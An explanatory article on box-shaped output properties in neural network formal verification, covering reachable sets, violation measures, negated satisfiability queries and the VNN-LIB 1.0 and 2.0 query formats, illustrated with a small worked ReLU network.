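# Box-shaped output properties in the formal verification of neural networks

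## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves on a whole set of inputs, not just the ones someone has tried. The user specifies the set of inputs and the condition the outputs must meet. A program called a verifier then looks for either a proof that every input in the set gives an acceptable output or an input that doesn't. The simplest kind of condition is a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit on each output.

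According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), researchers first tried to verify neural networks in the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. Interest revived in the mid-2010s, after experiments showed that minimal changes to an input could make an otherwise accurate network respond wrongly. A much-studied test case since 2017 is a group of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

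### A trained network is a fixed function

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero.

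Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the computation at layer i as zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ is the table of weights, bᵢ the list of biases and σᵢ the activation function. The network f is the composition of its layers. The weights and biases are learned from data during training and then stay fixed. The trained network is an ordinary mathematical function. The same input always gives the same output, and a ReLU network uses only addition, multiplication by constants and comparison with zero.

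A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. The first example in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) is a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). Its graph is flat at zero up to x = −0.5 and then rises with slope 2. Larger ReLU networks can have many more pieces. Each combination of ReLUs that pass their input and ReLUs that output zero gives one linear formula, valid on one region of the input space.

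Verifiers often idealise networks as functions on the real numbers, although computers usually run them in finite-precision arithmetic (Roy, Antony and colleagues, *VNN-LIB 2.0*, 2026). The definitions below concern the function on the real numbers.

A network small enough to check by hand has one input x, which ranges over [−1, 1], two hidden nodes and two outputs:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x)

y1 = h1 + h2, y2 = h1 − h2

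All biases are zero, and the output nodes apply no ReLU, so y2 can be negative. Three inputs give these values:

| x | h1 | h2 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The pattern in the table, y1 = |x| and y2 = x, holds for every input x, and two cases prove it. If x ≥ 0, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so both outputs equal x. If x < 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 = −x, so y1 = −x = |x| and y2 = x.

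A network's reachable set is the set of all outputs it produces on a given input set. For this network and the inputs from −1 to 1, the reachable set contains exactly the points (|x|, x). With y2 on the horizontal axis and y1 on the vertical axis, these points form a V with its tip at the origin and its arms ending at y1 = 1. The V is a bent line, so it has no area. The two outputs cannot vary independently, because x determines both.

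### Why testing is not enough

The two-case argument covers infinitely many inputs in a few lines. Testing cannot do this, because a test checks one specific input (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*), and a continuous range always contains inputs that nobody has tried.

Testing can miss a counterexample even in the small network. The claim that y1 is greater than zero for every x in [−1, 1] is false, since y1 = 0 at x = 0. But a tester who tries 1,000 evenly spaced inputs, including both endpoints, finds a positive y1 each time, with a smallest value of 1/999. With 1,001 evenly spaced inputs, the tester would have found the exception, but only by luck.

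Search methods more sophisticated than a grid search find many errors in real networks, and verifiers often run one first because it takes little compute. But a search that finds no error doesn't prove that there is none. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test cases with known answers so that they could catch verifiers that claim false proofs. For each of 26 small networks, they picked ten inputs in advance and trained the network to misclassify them while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods, and with a gradient-guided search, which they restarted 1,000 times with 5,000 steps each. The attacks found no error in 206 of the 260 cases, even though each contained one.

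These networks took only 10 to 75 numbers as input, so the attacks did not fail because the inputs were large. The misclassified regions were thin. On the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured this, the nearest correctly classified point was on average less than 0.001 from the planted error, while the attacks had to search a range of 0.5 in each direction for one network and 0.2 for the other. Ordinary training is not designed to hide errors in this way, so the experiment does not estimate how often a strong search misses an error in practice.

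### The form of a specification

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. In the standard form, which Liu and colleagues use throughout their survey, the statement consists of an input set X and a set Y of acceptable outputs:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

Albarghouthi calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition, terms from the verification of ordinary programs. For the small network, X could be the interval [−1, 1] and Y the set of all output pairs with y1 ≤ 1. The specification holds exactly when the reachable set lies inside Y. Here it does, since |x| never exceeds 1 on that interval.

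*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) gives a simple example from control, a thermostat in which a small network switches a heater on and off to keep a room between 17 and 23 °C. The network's inputs are the temperature and the heater's current mode (1 for on, 0 for off), and its output is 15 to heat or 0 to stop heating. One sensible requirement is that the heater should switch off when the room is nearly too warm. For this requirement, X contains every temperature from 22 to 23 °C with the mode set to 1, and Y contains the single value 0.

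For classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input must not change the predicted class. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an input that the network correctly classifies as c. Then X contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most some ε, and Y contains every list of scores in which the score of c is higher than all the others. Albarghouthi's example uses a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten 7, with pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1. Even if each pixel could take only the two extreme values in its range, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ pictures to test, or about 10²³⁶.

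Robustness is a local property. A proof for one picture of a 7 covers only the pictures close to it and gives no information about 7s in another person's handwriting. Proving that a network recognises every 7 would require a mathematical definition of the pictures that count as a 7, and nobody has one. Albarghouthi points out that people use neural networks largely for tasks that they cannot define in this way. For such tasks, we can prove particular desirable properties but not full correctness. Someone has to think of these properties and write them down, which Albarghouthi suspects is harder than proving them.

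Some useful conditions tie the output to the input, so that no fixed set Y can express them directly. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, study a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. A network receives the current and the previous reading of the car's position, p and q, and returns a change in velocity. For all readings between −3.25 and 3.25, it must satisfy

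|f(p, q) + 2p − q| < 1.25.

When both readings are 0, the output must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. When both are 1, it must lie between −2.25 and 0.25, which allows a strong correction in one direction and hardly any in the other. A common workaround is to pass the inputs through the network unchanged, as extra outputs, so that a condition relating inputs to outputs can be written using outputs only. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the designers of an aircraft taxiing benchmark did this.

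The inequality is only one part of the car's safety proof, since it does not mention wind or the edge of the road. Daggitt and colleagues prove separately that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road indefinitely, provided that the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. They carry out this second proof, which concerns the physics and the surrounding software, in a different kind of tool, so the neural network verifier only has to check the inequality.

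### What a verifier may answer

A verifier can report that a property is proved, that it is violated, or that the outcome is unknown, but the labels differ between tools. In their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show that the verifier α,β-CROWN prints "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Tools that treat the task as a satisfiability problem search for a violation, so they print UNSAT when the property is proved and SAT when it is violated.

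A counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y, shows that the property is violated. For the false claim that y1 is always positive, x = 0 is the only counterexample. The thermostat also fails its specification. The analysis found temperatures between 22 and 23 °C at which the network keeps heating, then computed the complete set of such inputs.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof can't be checked this way because its claim covers every input in X. The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, use this difference when two tools contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tool reporting a violation then has to justify its answer. The organisers run the network on that tool's counterexample and accept the answer only if the counterexample is valid.

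A verification method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer; Liu and colleagues also require its reports of violations to be correct. Soundness or completeness alone is of little use, because a program that always prints "unknown" is sound, and one that always prints "proved" is complete, since it never leaves a question open or reports a violation wrongly.

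Many practical methods are sound but incomplete. They save time by computing a larger set that contains the reachable set and is easier to describe. Suppose that such a method establishes only that y1 ≤ 2 for the small network. This loose bound proves that y1 ≤ 3, but not that y1 ≤ 1.5. The method has to answer "unknown" to the second property, even though y1 never exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues note that some incomplete methods report a violation whenever the enlarged set extends beyond Y. Without a counterexample, such a report does not show that the property is false.

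Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that when the bounds are too loose to decide, a complete verifier usually splits the problem into parts, computes new bounds for each, and repeats. For the small network, a single split at x = 0 is enough and gives the two cases of the hand proof. On larger networks, the number of parts can grow very quickly, and the verifier may reach its time limit without an answer.

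The field treats a wrong answer as much worse than no answer, and the competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

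## What is a box-shaped output property?

A box limits each output of a network separately. For a network with m outputs y₁, …, yₘ, it is the set of all points that satisfy

lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

A box is an interval when the network has one output, and a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes when it has two. In any number of dimensions, it is called a hyperrectangle.

A limit may be infinite, which means there is no limit on that side. The condition y1 ≤ 1 on the small network is therefore a box with one finite limit and three infinite ones. The two limits on an output may also be equal. The thermostat network had to output exactly 0 when the room was nearly too warm, which is the box [0, 0]. Liu and colleagues describe a box by its centre c and a list r of half-widths, and write |y − c| ≤ r. This form is shorter, but it covers only boxes with finite limits.

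For the small network, where y1 = |x| and y2 = x, one possible requirement is that the outputs stay in the box

S = [−0.5, 1.5] × [−1.5, 1.5].

The first interval limits y1 and the second limits y2. The centre of S is (0.5, 0), and its half-widths are 1 and 1.5.

A box in m dimensions, one for each output, takes only 2m limits to describe, one for each face, even though it has 2ᵐ corners. With ten outputs, that is 20 limits and 1,024 corners. A program can check whether a point lies in the box by comparing each coordinate with its two limits, without computing the corners.

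### Boxes and other shapes

Many useful output conditions are not boxes. The table shows the most common shapes, where C is a matrix of coefficients and c and d are vectors, except that d is a single number for a half-space.

| Shape | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Box | lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i | −0.5 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.5 and −1.5 ≤ y2 ≤ 1.5 |
| Half-space | c·y ≤ d | y2 − y1 ≤ 0 |
| Polytope | Cy ≤ d | y1 ≤ y2 and y1 ≤ y3 |
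| Union | at least one of several conditions holds | y1 > y2 or y1 > y3 |

Every box is a polytope, since each finite limit is a linear inequality. The polytope in the table expresses "output 1 is the smallest" for a network with three outputs, and the union expresses its opposite. Local robustness uses a polytope of the same kind, but with strict inequalities.

In a box, the values allowed for one output never depend on the value of another, so a box cannot express a comparison between outputs, such as y1 ≤ y2. The points (0, 1) and (5, 6) both satisfy this condition. Any box that contains them also contains (5, 1), because 5 is within its limits for the first output and 1 is within its limits for the second. But (5, 1) violates the condition, since 5 is greater than 1.

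*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines a class of specifications that is equivalent to boxes. Its specifications are linear inequalities joined by "and", with rational constants, and a specification is called simple if each inequality contains only one variable. An inequality such as −2y ≤ 3 then sets a lower limit, y ≥ −1.5, and if several inequalities limit the same variable on the same side, only the tightest one matters. A simple specification therefore describes a single box, which may have infinite limits or, if the inequalities contradict each other, be empty. It cannot describe two separate boxes because the language has no "or". Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard for simple specifications.

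### Staying inside a box and staying out of one

A box can describe where a network's outputs must lie or where they must never lie. Control engineers often need both kinds of requirement. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), every trajectory of a physical system steered by a neural network must reach a goal set and must avoid a set of unsafe states at each time step. For a network on its own, the corresponding requirements are that the reachable set lies entirely inside a safe box and does not intersect an unsafe box.

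In principle, either requirement can replace the other. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) defines verification in general as a proof that no input leads to an unsafe set U, and U may be everything outside a safe box. But the outside of a box is a union of half-spaces, one for each finite limit, rather than another box, so the two requirements behave differently.

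Whether the outputs stay in a safe box can be checked one output at a time. Output yᵢ stays between its limits lᵢ and uᵢ exactly when its smallest value on the input set is at least lᵢ and its largest is at most uᵢ. The network satisfies the property if and only if every output passes both checks, so m outputs give 2m checks, each on the maximum or minimum of a single output.

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) made this computation a verification problem in its own right. Given a network with one output, a closed and bounded input set and a tolerance δ, the task is to find an interval that contains every output and extends past the true minimum and maximum by at most δ. If the true maximum is less than δ below the output's upper limit, the computed bound may exceed that limit. Determining whether the output stays within the limit then requires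 repeating the computation with a smaller δ.

The exact minimum and maximum of every output together define the interval hull, the smallest box that contains the reachable set. JuliaReach's *Box Approximation*, the documentation of a software library for computing with sets, gives this recipe: take the lowest and highest coordinate of the set in each dimension. For the small network with x in [−1, 1], y1 ranges from 0 to 1 and y2 from −1 to 1, so the interval hull is [0, 1] × [−1, 1]. Four comparisons show that it lies in S:

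- the smallest y1 is 0, and the limit is −0.5
- the largest y1 is 1, and the limit is 1.5
- the smallest y2 is −1, and the limit is −1.5
- the largest y2 is 1, and the limit is 1.5

The hull also contains many points that the network never produces. Checking whether the hull lies in a safe box still gives the correct answer for the reachable set, because any box that contains the reachable set also contains the hull.

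Other polytopes can also be checked one face at a time. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) encloses a network's outputs by choosing finitely many directions c and bounding the maximum of c·f(x) for each, which gives one optimisation problem per face. For a box, the directions run along the axes, so each problem involves a single output rather than a linear combination of several.

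Avoiding an unsafe box is harder to break up. Suppose that the small network must never produce an output in

A = [0, 0.2] × [0.5, 1].

A lies entirely inside the interval hull, but no input produces an output in A. Every output of the network satisfies y1 = |y2|. In A, y2 is at least 0.5, so y1 would also have to be at least 0.5, but A only allows y1 up to 0.2.

A check of one output at a time would miss this. The input x = 0.1 gives the output (0.1, 0.1), which meets both limits on y1. The input x = 0.7 gives (0.7, 0.7), which meets both limits on y2. An output must meet all four limits at once to be in A, and no input produces such an output. The same effect occurs inside a network when a verifier bounds each neuron separately. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such bounds can admit combinations of values that the network never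 produces together. Albarghouthi calls boxes "non-relational" for this reason. His example is a network that outputs the pair (x, x) for inputs between 0 and 1. The smallest box around these pairs is the full unit square, which includes pairs the network never outputs, such as (0, 1).

A verifier can still use separate ranges to prove that some unsafe boxes are unreachable. For example, the range of y1 alone rules out an unsafe box that requires y1 to lie between 1.2 and 1.4. More generally, a verifier can enclose all outputs in a larger set and check that this set does not intersect the unsafe one, as *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) explains. But no single enclosing box can rule out A, because any box around the reachable set contains the hull, and the hull contains A.

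Two boxes are enough if we cut the input interval at x = 0.4. For inputs from −1 to 0.4, y2 is at most 0.4, too low for A. For inputs from 0.4 to 1, y1 is at least 0.4, too high for A.

Output ranges can prove that a classifier is robust but not that it isn't, because they don't show how the outputs vary together. This is easy to overlook. Dutta and colleagues suggest using output ranges to check classifiers, and state that a label is possible if and only if the box formed by the ranges contains a point where that label has the highest score. The box does contain such a point whenever some input produces the label, but the converse is false because the network may be unable to reach that point. For example, suppose we add a bias of 0.1 to y1 in the small network and treat the outputs as the scores of two classes. Then y1 = |x| + 0.1 is always greater than y2 = x, so class 2 never wins. Yet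 the ranges are [0.1, 1.1] and [−1, 1], and their box contains (0.1, 1), where class 2 would win.

### Measuring a violation

A single number can express whether a point lies in a box and by how much. For a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, define the violation function

v(y) = maxᵢ max(lᵢ − yᵢ, yᵢ − uᵢ).

The term lᵢ − yᵢ is positive when output i is below its lower limit, and yᵢ − uᵢ is positive when it is above its upper limit. A term for an infinite limit is −∞, so it never affects the maximum. Since v(y) is the largest of all these terms, it is at most 0 exactly when y lies in the box, including its boundary. Outside the box, v(y) is the largest amount by which any single output breaks a limit. Inside, −v(y) is the distance to the nearest face.

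Both kinds of property now become statements about v:

- The network stays in a safe box if the maximum of v(f(x)) over the input set is at most 0.
- The network avoids an unsafe box if the minimum of v(f(x)) over the input set is greater than 0.

For S, the terms simplify to v(f(x)) = max(−0.5 − |x|, |x| − 1.5) for x from −1 to 1. The maximum is −0.5, reached at x = 0 and at both ends of the interval, so the network's output stays in S with a margin of 0.5.

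For A, the relevant terms near the minimum are x − 0.2, the amount by which y1 is too large, and 0.5 − x, the amount by which y2 is too small. As x increases, the first grows and the second shrinks. Both equal 0.15 at x = 0.35, where v reaches its minimum. The network therefore avoids A by 0.15. We could move every face of A outwards by any amount less than 0.15 and the network would still avoid it.

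Many verifiers work with a number of this kind. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) adds layers to the network until it has a single output that is positive whenever the property holds. The verifier then only has to determine whether the minimum of that output over the input set is positive. If it is, the minimum is the margin by which the property holds. In one example, a network computes −|x₁ + x₂| for inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is that its output is greater than −5. The added layer adds 5 to this output. The minimum of the result is 1, so the property holds by that margin.

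The violation function fits this scheme because it only uses linear operations and maxima, and a ReLU network can compute the maximum of two numbers as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. The added layers compute v for an unsafe box and −v for a safe box, although in the safe case a strict test for a positive value also rejects outputs exactly on the boundary. Even avoiding an unsafe box then reduces to checking whether a single number is positive. Bunel and colleagues point out that this does not make the problem easier, because the verifier now has to analyse the relation between the outputs as part of the network.

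A verifier that cannot compute the exact minimum can look for a lower bound. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure, which is to enclose the outputs in a larger set and minimise the property's function over that set. A positive result proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive. Using the interval hull as the enclosure gives the exact margin of 0.5 for the safe box S, but it gives −0.1 for the unsafe box A, where the true minimum is 0.15. The negative value comes from points in the middle of A, which are in the hull but not in the reachable set.

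### Turning other conditions into boxes

One extra linear layer can turn any polytope into a box. Suppose that the outputs must satisfy Cy ≤ d. Add a layer that computes

z = Cy − d.

The condition on the new outputs is z ≤ 0, which is a box with an upper limit of 0 on each coordinate and no lower limits. Liu and colleagues use this construction and then add a maximum over the coordinates of z, so that only one number has to be at most 0.

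For the condition that output 1 is the smallest of three, the layer computes z1 = y1 − y2 and z2 = y1 − y3, which must both be at most 0. If output 1 must not be the smallest, the new outputs must lie outside this box. If the original condition excludes ties, as robustness does, the inequality becomes z < 0 and the boundary no longer belongs to the box. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer's *DNNV*, a tool that translates verification problems between formats, handles strict inequalities by lowering the constant to the next number the computer can represent.

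The small network shows what the extra layer can achieve. Its second output never exceeds its first, since x ≤ |x|. The ranges of y1 and y2 do not prove this, because their box contains (0, 1). Now add the output z = y2 − y1. Since y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h1 − h2, the new output is

z = (h1 − h2) − (h1 + h2) = −2·h2.

The hidden node h2 is a ReLU and cannot be negative, so z ≤ 0 for every input. The exact range of z for x in [−1, 1] is [−2, 0].

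This only works if the verifier combines the new layer with the network before it computes bounds. If it computes separate ranges for y1 and y2 first and then subtracts them, it gets −2 ≤ z ≤ 1 and cannot prove the property. DNNV merges consecutive linear layers when it prepares the network, which produces −2·h2 here.

The output z also proves that the network avoids A. Every point of A has y2 ≥ 0.5 and y1 ≤ 0.2, so y2 − y1 is at least 0.3 throughout A, but y2 − y1 never exceeds 0 for the network's outputs. This proof uses a single limit on a well-chosen combination of outputs instead of four limits considered together.

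No such combination exists for some other unsafe boxes. The box [0.6, 0.8] × [−0.1, 0.1] is also unreachable, since y1 is at most 0.1 when y2 is between −0.1 and 0.1. But the box lies between the two arms of the V, and any half-space that contains both arms also contains everything between them. No limit on a weighted sum of the outputs can therefore separate this box from the reachable set, so the verifier has to split the inputs or use the maximum in the violation function.

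Shriver and colleagues' DNNV uses a related construction to let verifiers check properties they do not support directly. It writes the violations of a property as one or more polytopes Ay ≤ b, where A is a table of coefficients. For each polytope, it adds a layer that computes ReLU(Ay − b) and another that sums the results. The sum is 0 exactly when the output is a violation, so the verifier has to prove that the sum is always positive. For the unsafe box of the small network, the smallest sum is 0.3, twice the minimum of v, because at x = 0.35 both outputs miss the box by 0.15 and the sum counts both.

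In the study by Shriver and colleagues, 223 combinations of a verifier and a set of test problems could potentially work together. DNNV raised the number that did work from 68 to 166. The extra layers account for only part of this gain, since DNNV also converts file formats and simplifies networks.

### Why boxes suit verifiers

People often know a quantity's limits before they know anything about the network that computes it. Dutta and colleagues mention a car's throttle, which has a rated range. An engineer can write this range as a box without deciding how the throttle should relate to any other output.

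For a safe box, the verifier can check each limit separately. It can run the checks in parallel, or give more time to the limits where the margin is small. If it proves 19 of 20 limits and runs out of time on the last, the 19 proofs remain valid. A counterexample to any one limit refutes the whole property.

Several methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues, including Reluplex and MIPVerify, search directly for a violation and need the set of violating outputs to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An unsafe box is convex, so these methods can cover it in a single search. The region outside a safe box with finite limits is not convex, so they have to search beyond each face separately. Other methods in the survey accept only a single half-space as the output condition, or only an interval for a network with one output. A safe box suits these methods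 because each of its faces limits one output.

A violation of a safe box is also easy to interpret. Suppose we tighten S to [−0.5, 0.8] × [−1.5, 1.5]. The input x = 1 gives the output (1, 1), so v is now 0.2. This value comes from the term y1 − 0.8, so the first output is too high by 0.2, while the second is still within its limits. When outputs have different units, a term may be the largest only because of the choice of units, so it is better to report the excess for each output separately. Changing the units of an output and its limits together never changes the sign of v, so it cannot make a violated property appear to hold.

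## How does a property become a satisfiability query?

A satisfiability solver searches for one set of values that meets a list of constraints. It cannot check "for every input, the output is safe" directly, so we negate the property and have the solver search for an input whose output is unsafe.

### From "for every" to "there is"

A specification has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

It is false exactly when the following statement is true:

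there is an x in X such that f(x) is not in Y.

The second statement is the query. SAT means that such an x exists, and that x is a counterexample to the property. UNSAT means that no input in X gives an output outside Y, so the property holds.

Only the output condition changes in this step. The specification is an if-then statement: if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y. Such a statement fails only when the first part is true and the second is false, so the input constraints go into the query unchanged. For the small network and the false claim that y1 never exceeds 0.8, the query is whether some x satisfies

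−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y1 > 0.8,

where y1 is the network's first output at x. A solver might return x = 0.9, or x = −1, or any other input that works. Nothing in the query makes it look for the worst violation.

A mistake in the input constraints can also produce UNSAT. If someone types 1 ≤ x ≤ −1, no input meets the constraints, so the answer is UNSAT for every output condition and every property appears to hold. A second query with only the input constraints exposes the error, because it returns UNSAT when it should return SAT.

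### Leaving a box and entering one

An output lies in the safe box S = [−0.5, 1.5] × [−1.5, 1.5] if four inequalities hold together. De Morgan's rule gives the opposite of such a statement: "not (P and Q)" means the same as "(not P) or (not Q)". An output has therefore left S if

y1 < −0.5 or y1 > 1.5 or y2 < −1.5 or y2 > 1.5.

This is a disjunction, so an input satisfies it exactly when it satisfies at least one of the four parts. We can therefore give the solver four small queries instead of one large one. A safe box with m outputs produces 2m queries, minus one for each infinite limit. The property holds if every answer is UNSAT, and a single SAT answer refutes it. For S, all four answers are UNSAT.

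For the unsafe box A = [0, 0.2] × [0.5, 1], a violation is an output inside the box:

y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≤ 0.2 and y2 ≥ 0.5 and y2 ≤ 1.

This is a conjunction, so every condition must hold at once. It takes a single query, however many outputs the network has. We can't split it into separate queries, because a different input could satisfy each one. For A, the answer is UNSAT.

The difference grows with several boxes. If a network must avoid five unsafe boxes, five queries are enough. But if its outputs may lie in any one of k safe boxes, a violation has to be outside all of them, so it must break at least one limit of every box. Most solvers take such a condition in disjunctive normal form, which is a disjunction of conjunctions. Each conjunction contains one broken limit per box, so there are (2m)ᵏ conjunctions. For two outputs and ten safe boxes, that is 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. Some are contradictory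 and can be dropped, but an "or" between safe boxes may still create far more work than the length of the formula suggests.

One way around this is to move the cases into the network, as the violation function does. The verifier Agate, which Ladner and colleagues list as an entrant in the 2026 competition, similarly combines all parts of a query into one model.

### What happens on the boundary

The negation of y1 ≤ 1.5 is y1 > 1.5. Some tools accept only non-strict inequalities, so the query uses y1 ≥ 1.5 instead. An output of exactly 1.5 then counts as a violation, even though S allows it.

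The choice between strict and non-strict queries makes no difference for S, because the outputs stay at least 0.5 away from every face. It matters when the limits are tight, as when the safe box is the interval hull [0, 1] × [−1, 1]. The property is then true and the four strict queries are all UNSAT, but the four non-strict queries are all SAT. The input x = 0 gives y1 = 0, x = 1 gives y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, and x = −1 gives y2 = −1. The non-strict form can therefore raise a false alarm, but it can't produce a false proof, because if no output reaches a limit, none crosses it.

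When the two limits on an output are equal, the non-strict form is useless. The thermostat network had to output exactly 0, so its output y violates the property when y < 0 or y > 0. The non-strict version, y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 0, is true of every number, so the query is SAT for any network.

An unsafe box includes its boundary, so its query must use non-strict inequalities to be exact. For example, the small network's output reaches the unsafe box [1, 2] × [0.5, 1] only at the boundary point (1, 1), when x = 1. If the query used y1 > 1 instead of y1 ≥ 1, it would be UNSAT, and the solver would miss a real violation.

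DNNV, the translation tool, moves the limit to the next representable number, so y1 > 1.5 becomes y1 ≥ b, where b is about 1.50000012 in 32-bit arithmetic. Shriver and colleagues prove that the two constraints are equivalent if no number lies between 1.5 and b, which they note is true of floating-point numbers but not of real numbers. A solver that treats the network as a function on the reals could therefore report a proof even though an output exceeds the limit by less than about 0.00000012. Such a proof would strictly be wrong, though an excess that small would matter in hardly any application.

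### VNN-LIB 1.0

Shriver and colleagues surveyed 13 early verifiers and found little overlap between the input formats they used for queries. For Reluplex, one of the first verifiers, the developers wrote each property into a custom version of the program.

VNN-LIB is the field's attempt at a shared format, and the annual competition has used it since its second edition. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, explain that it builds on two older standards. The trained network sits in a file of its own, in the ONNX format, which many machine learning frameworks can read and write. The property uses the syntax of SMT-LIB, the language of general-purpose satisfiability solvers. For the small network and the safe box S, the assertions are:

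```
; the input set
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))

; the outputs leave S
(assert (or (< Y_0 -0.5) (> Y_0 1.5)
            (< Y_1 -1.5) (> Y_1 1.5)))
```

Each operator comes before the values it applies to, so `(<= X_0 1.0)` means x ≤ 1. Names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. The numbering starts at 0, so `Y_0` is y1 and `Y_1` is y2. All assertions must hold together. For the unsafe box A, the last assertion gives way to four simple ones:

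```
(assert (>= Y_0 0.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.2))
(assert (>= Y_1 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_1 1.0))
```

Published descriptions differ on whether such a file describes the good outputs or the bad ones. Ladner and colleagues explain that a specification in the competition defines the counterexamples, so UNSAT means that the property holds. Demarchi and colleagues instead describe the output condition as the safe zone, and verification fails if an output can fall outside it.

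Their own example is a safe box. A network for adaptive cruise control receives a car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance between them, and suggests an acceleration y, which must lie between −3 and 1. Under the competition's reading, a file that asserts −3 ≤ y ≤ 1 has the opposite of the intended effect. A network with any output in range gets SAT, which counts as a violation, while a network whose every output is out of range gets UNSAT, which counts as a proof. The correct file asserts y < −3 or y > 1.

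### Four faults in version 1.0

Roy and colleagues, who set out the theory behind version 2.0, find four serious faults in its predecessor.

Nobody wrote down a formal syntax for VNN-LIB files, so developers each built their own parser, and the variants they accept are incompatible. *TorchVNNLIB*, a program that converts these files into a faster format, matches them against five common structures, which cover about 90% of the files in use. The rest include nested conditions and non-standard operators.

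Even the numbering of inputs can be misread. Demarchi and colleagues allow an entry in a table of inputs, such as a picture, to be identified either by its row and column or by a single running number. They state that the running number follows row-major order, which counts along each row in turn. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the pixel in row 2 and column 3, counting from zero, would then be number 2 × 28 + 3 = 59. But they print a formula that numbers the pixels down each column, which makes the same pixel number 2 + 28 × 3 = 86, so two careful programmers following the same page could constrain different pixels.

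The second fault is that a query can involve only one network, with one input and one output, though either may be a long list of numbers. But some properties compare two networks, or two runs of the same network on different inputs. Users have worked around this by merging the networks into one ONNX file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the solver then can't reuse what it derives about one copy for the other. The solver also checks the merged file rather than the files people will run.

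A third problem is that version 1.0 provides no way to specify whether a query is about the idealised network on the real numbers or the one that runs in floating-point arithmetic, so a user may mistake an answer about one for an answer about the other.

Finally, version 1.0 has no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule that turns a file into a mathematical problem. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a solver solves the right problem, or that a tool that rewrites queries preserves their meaning.

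SMT-LIB solved similar problems long ago, but they were easier to solve there because an SMT-LIB file contains the whole query. The meaning of a VNN-LIB query also depends on a network stored in a separate file, whose format keeps changing and has no formal semantics.

### What version 2.0 changes

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A query now begins with the version number, then declares its networks, and only then makes assertions about them. Leaving out the line with the version number, the query for S becomes:

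```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0] -0.5) (> Y[0] 1.5)
            (< Y[1] -1.5) (> Y[1] 1.5)))
```

The assertions have hardly changed, but the new declaration gives each input and output a name, a numeric type and a shape. The inputs and outputs are tensors, which are lists, tables or their higher-dimensional versions. Here X has one entry and Y has two. A program can now catch some mistakes before the solver starts, such as comparing values of different types or referring to `Y[2]` when Y has only the entries 0 and 1.

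The declaration doesn't name an ONNX file. The user matches declared networks to files when starting the solver, and so can reuse a query after exporting the network again with different internal names.

The word `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on the real numbers. Roy and colleagues take it to mean that the person writing the query acknowledges the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs on a computer. Writing `float32` instead makes the query about 32-bit arithmetic. Roy and colleagues considered declaring solvers that work with real numbers non-compliant, but decided this would be equally undesirable, since many existing solvers work that way.

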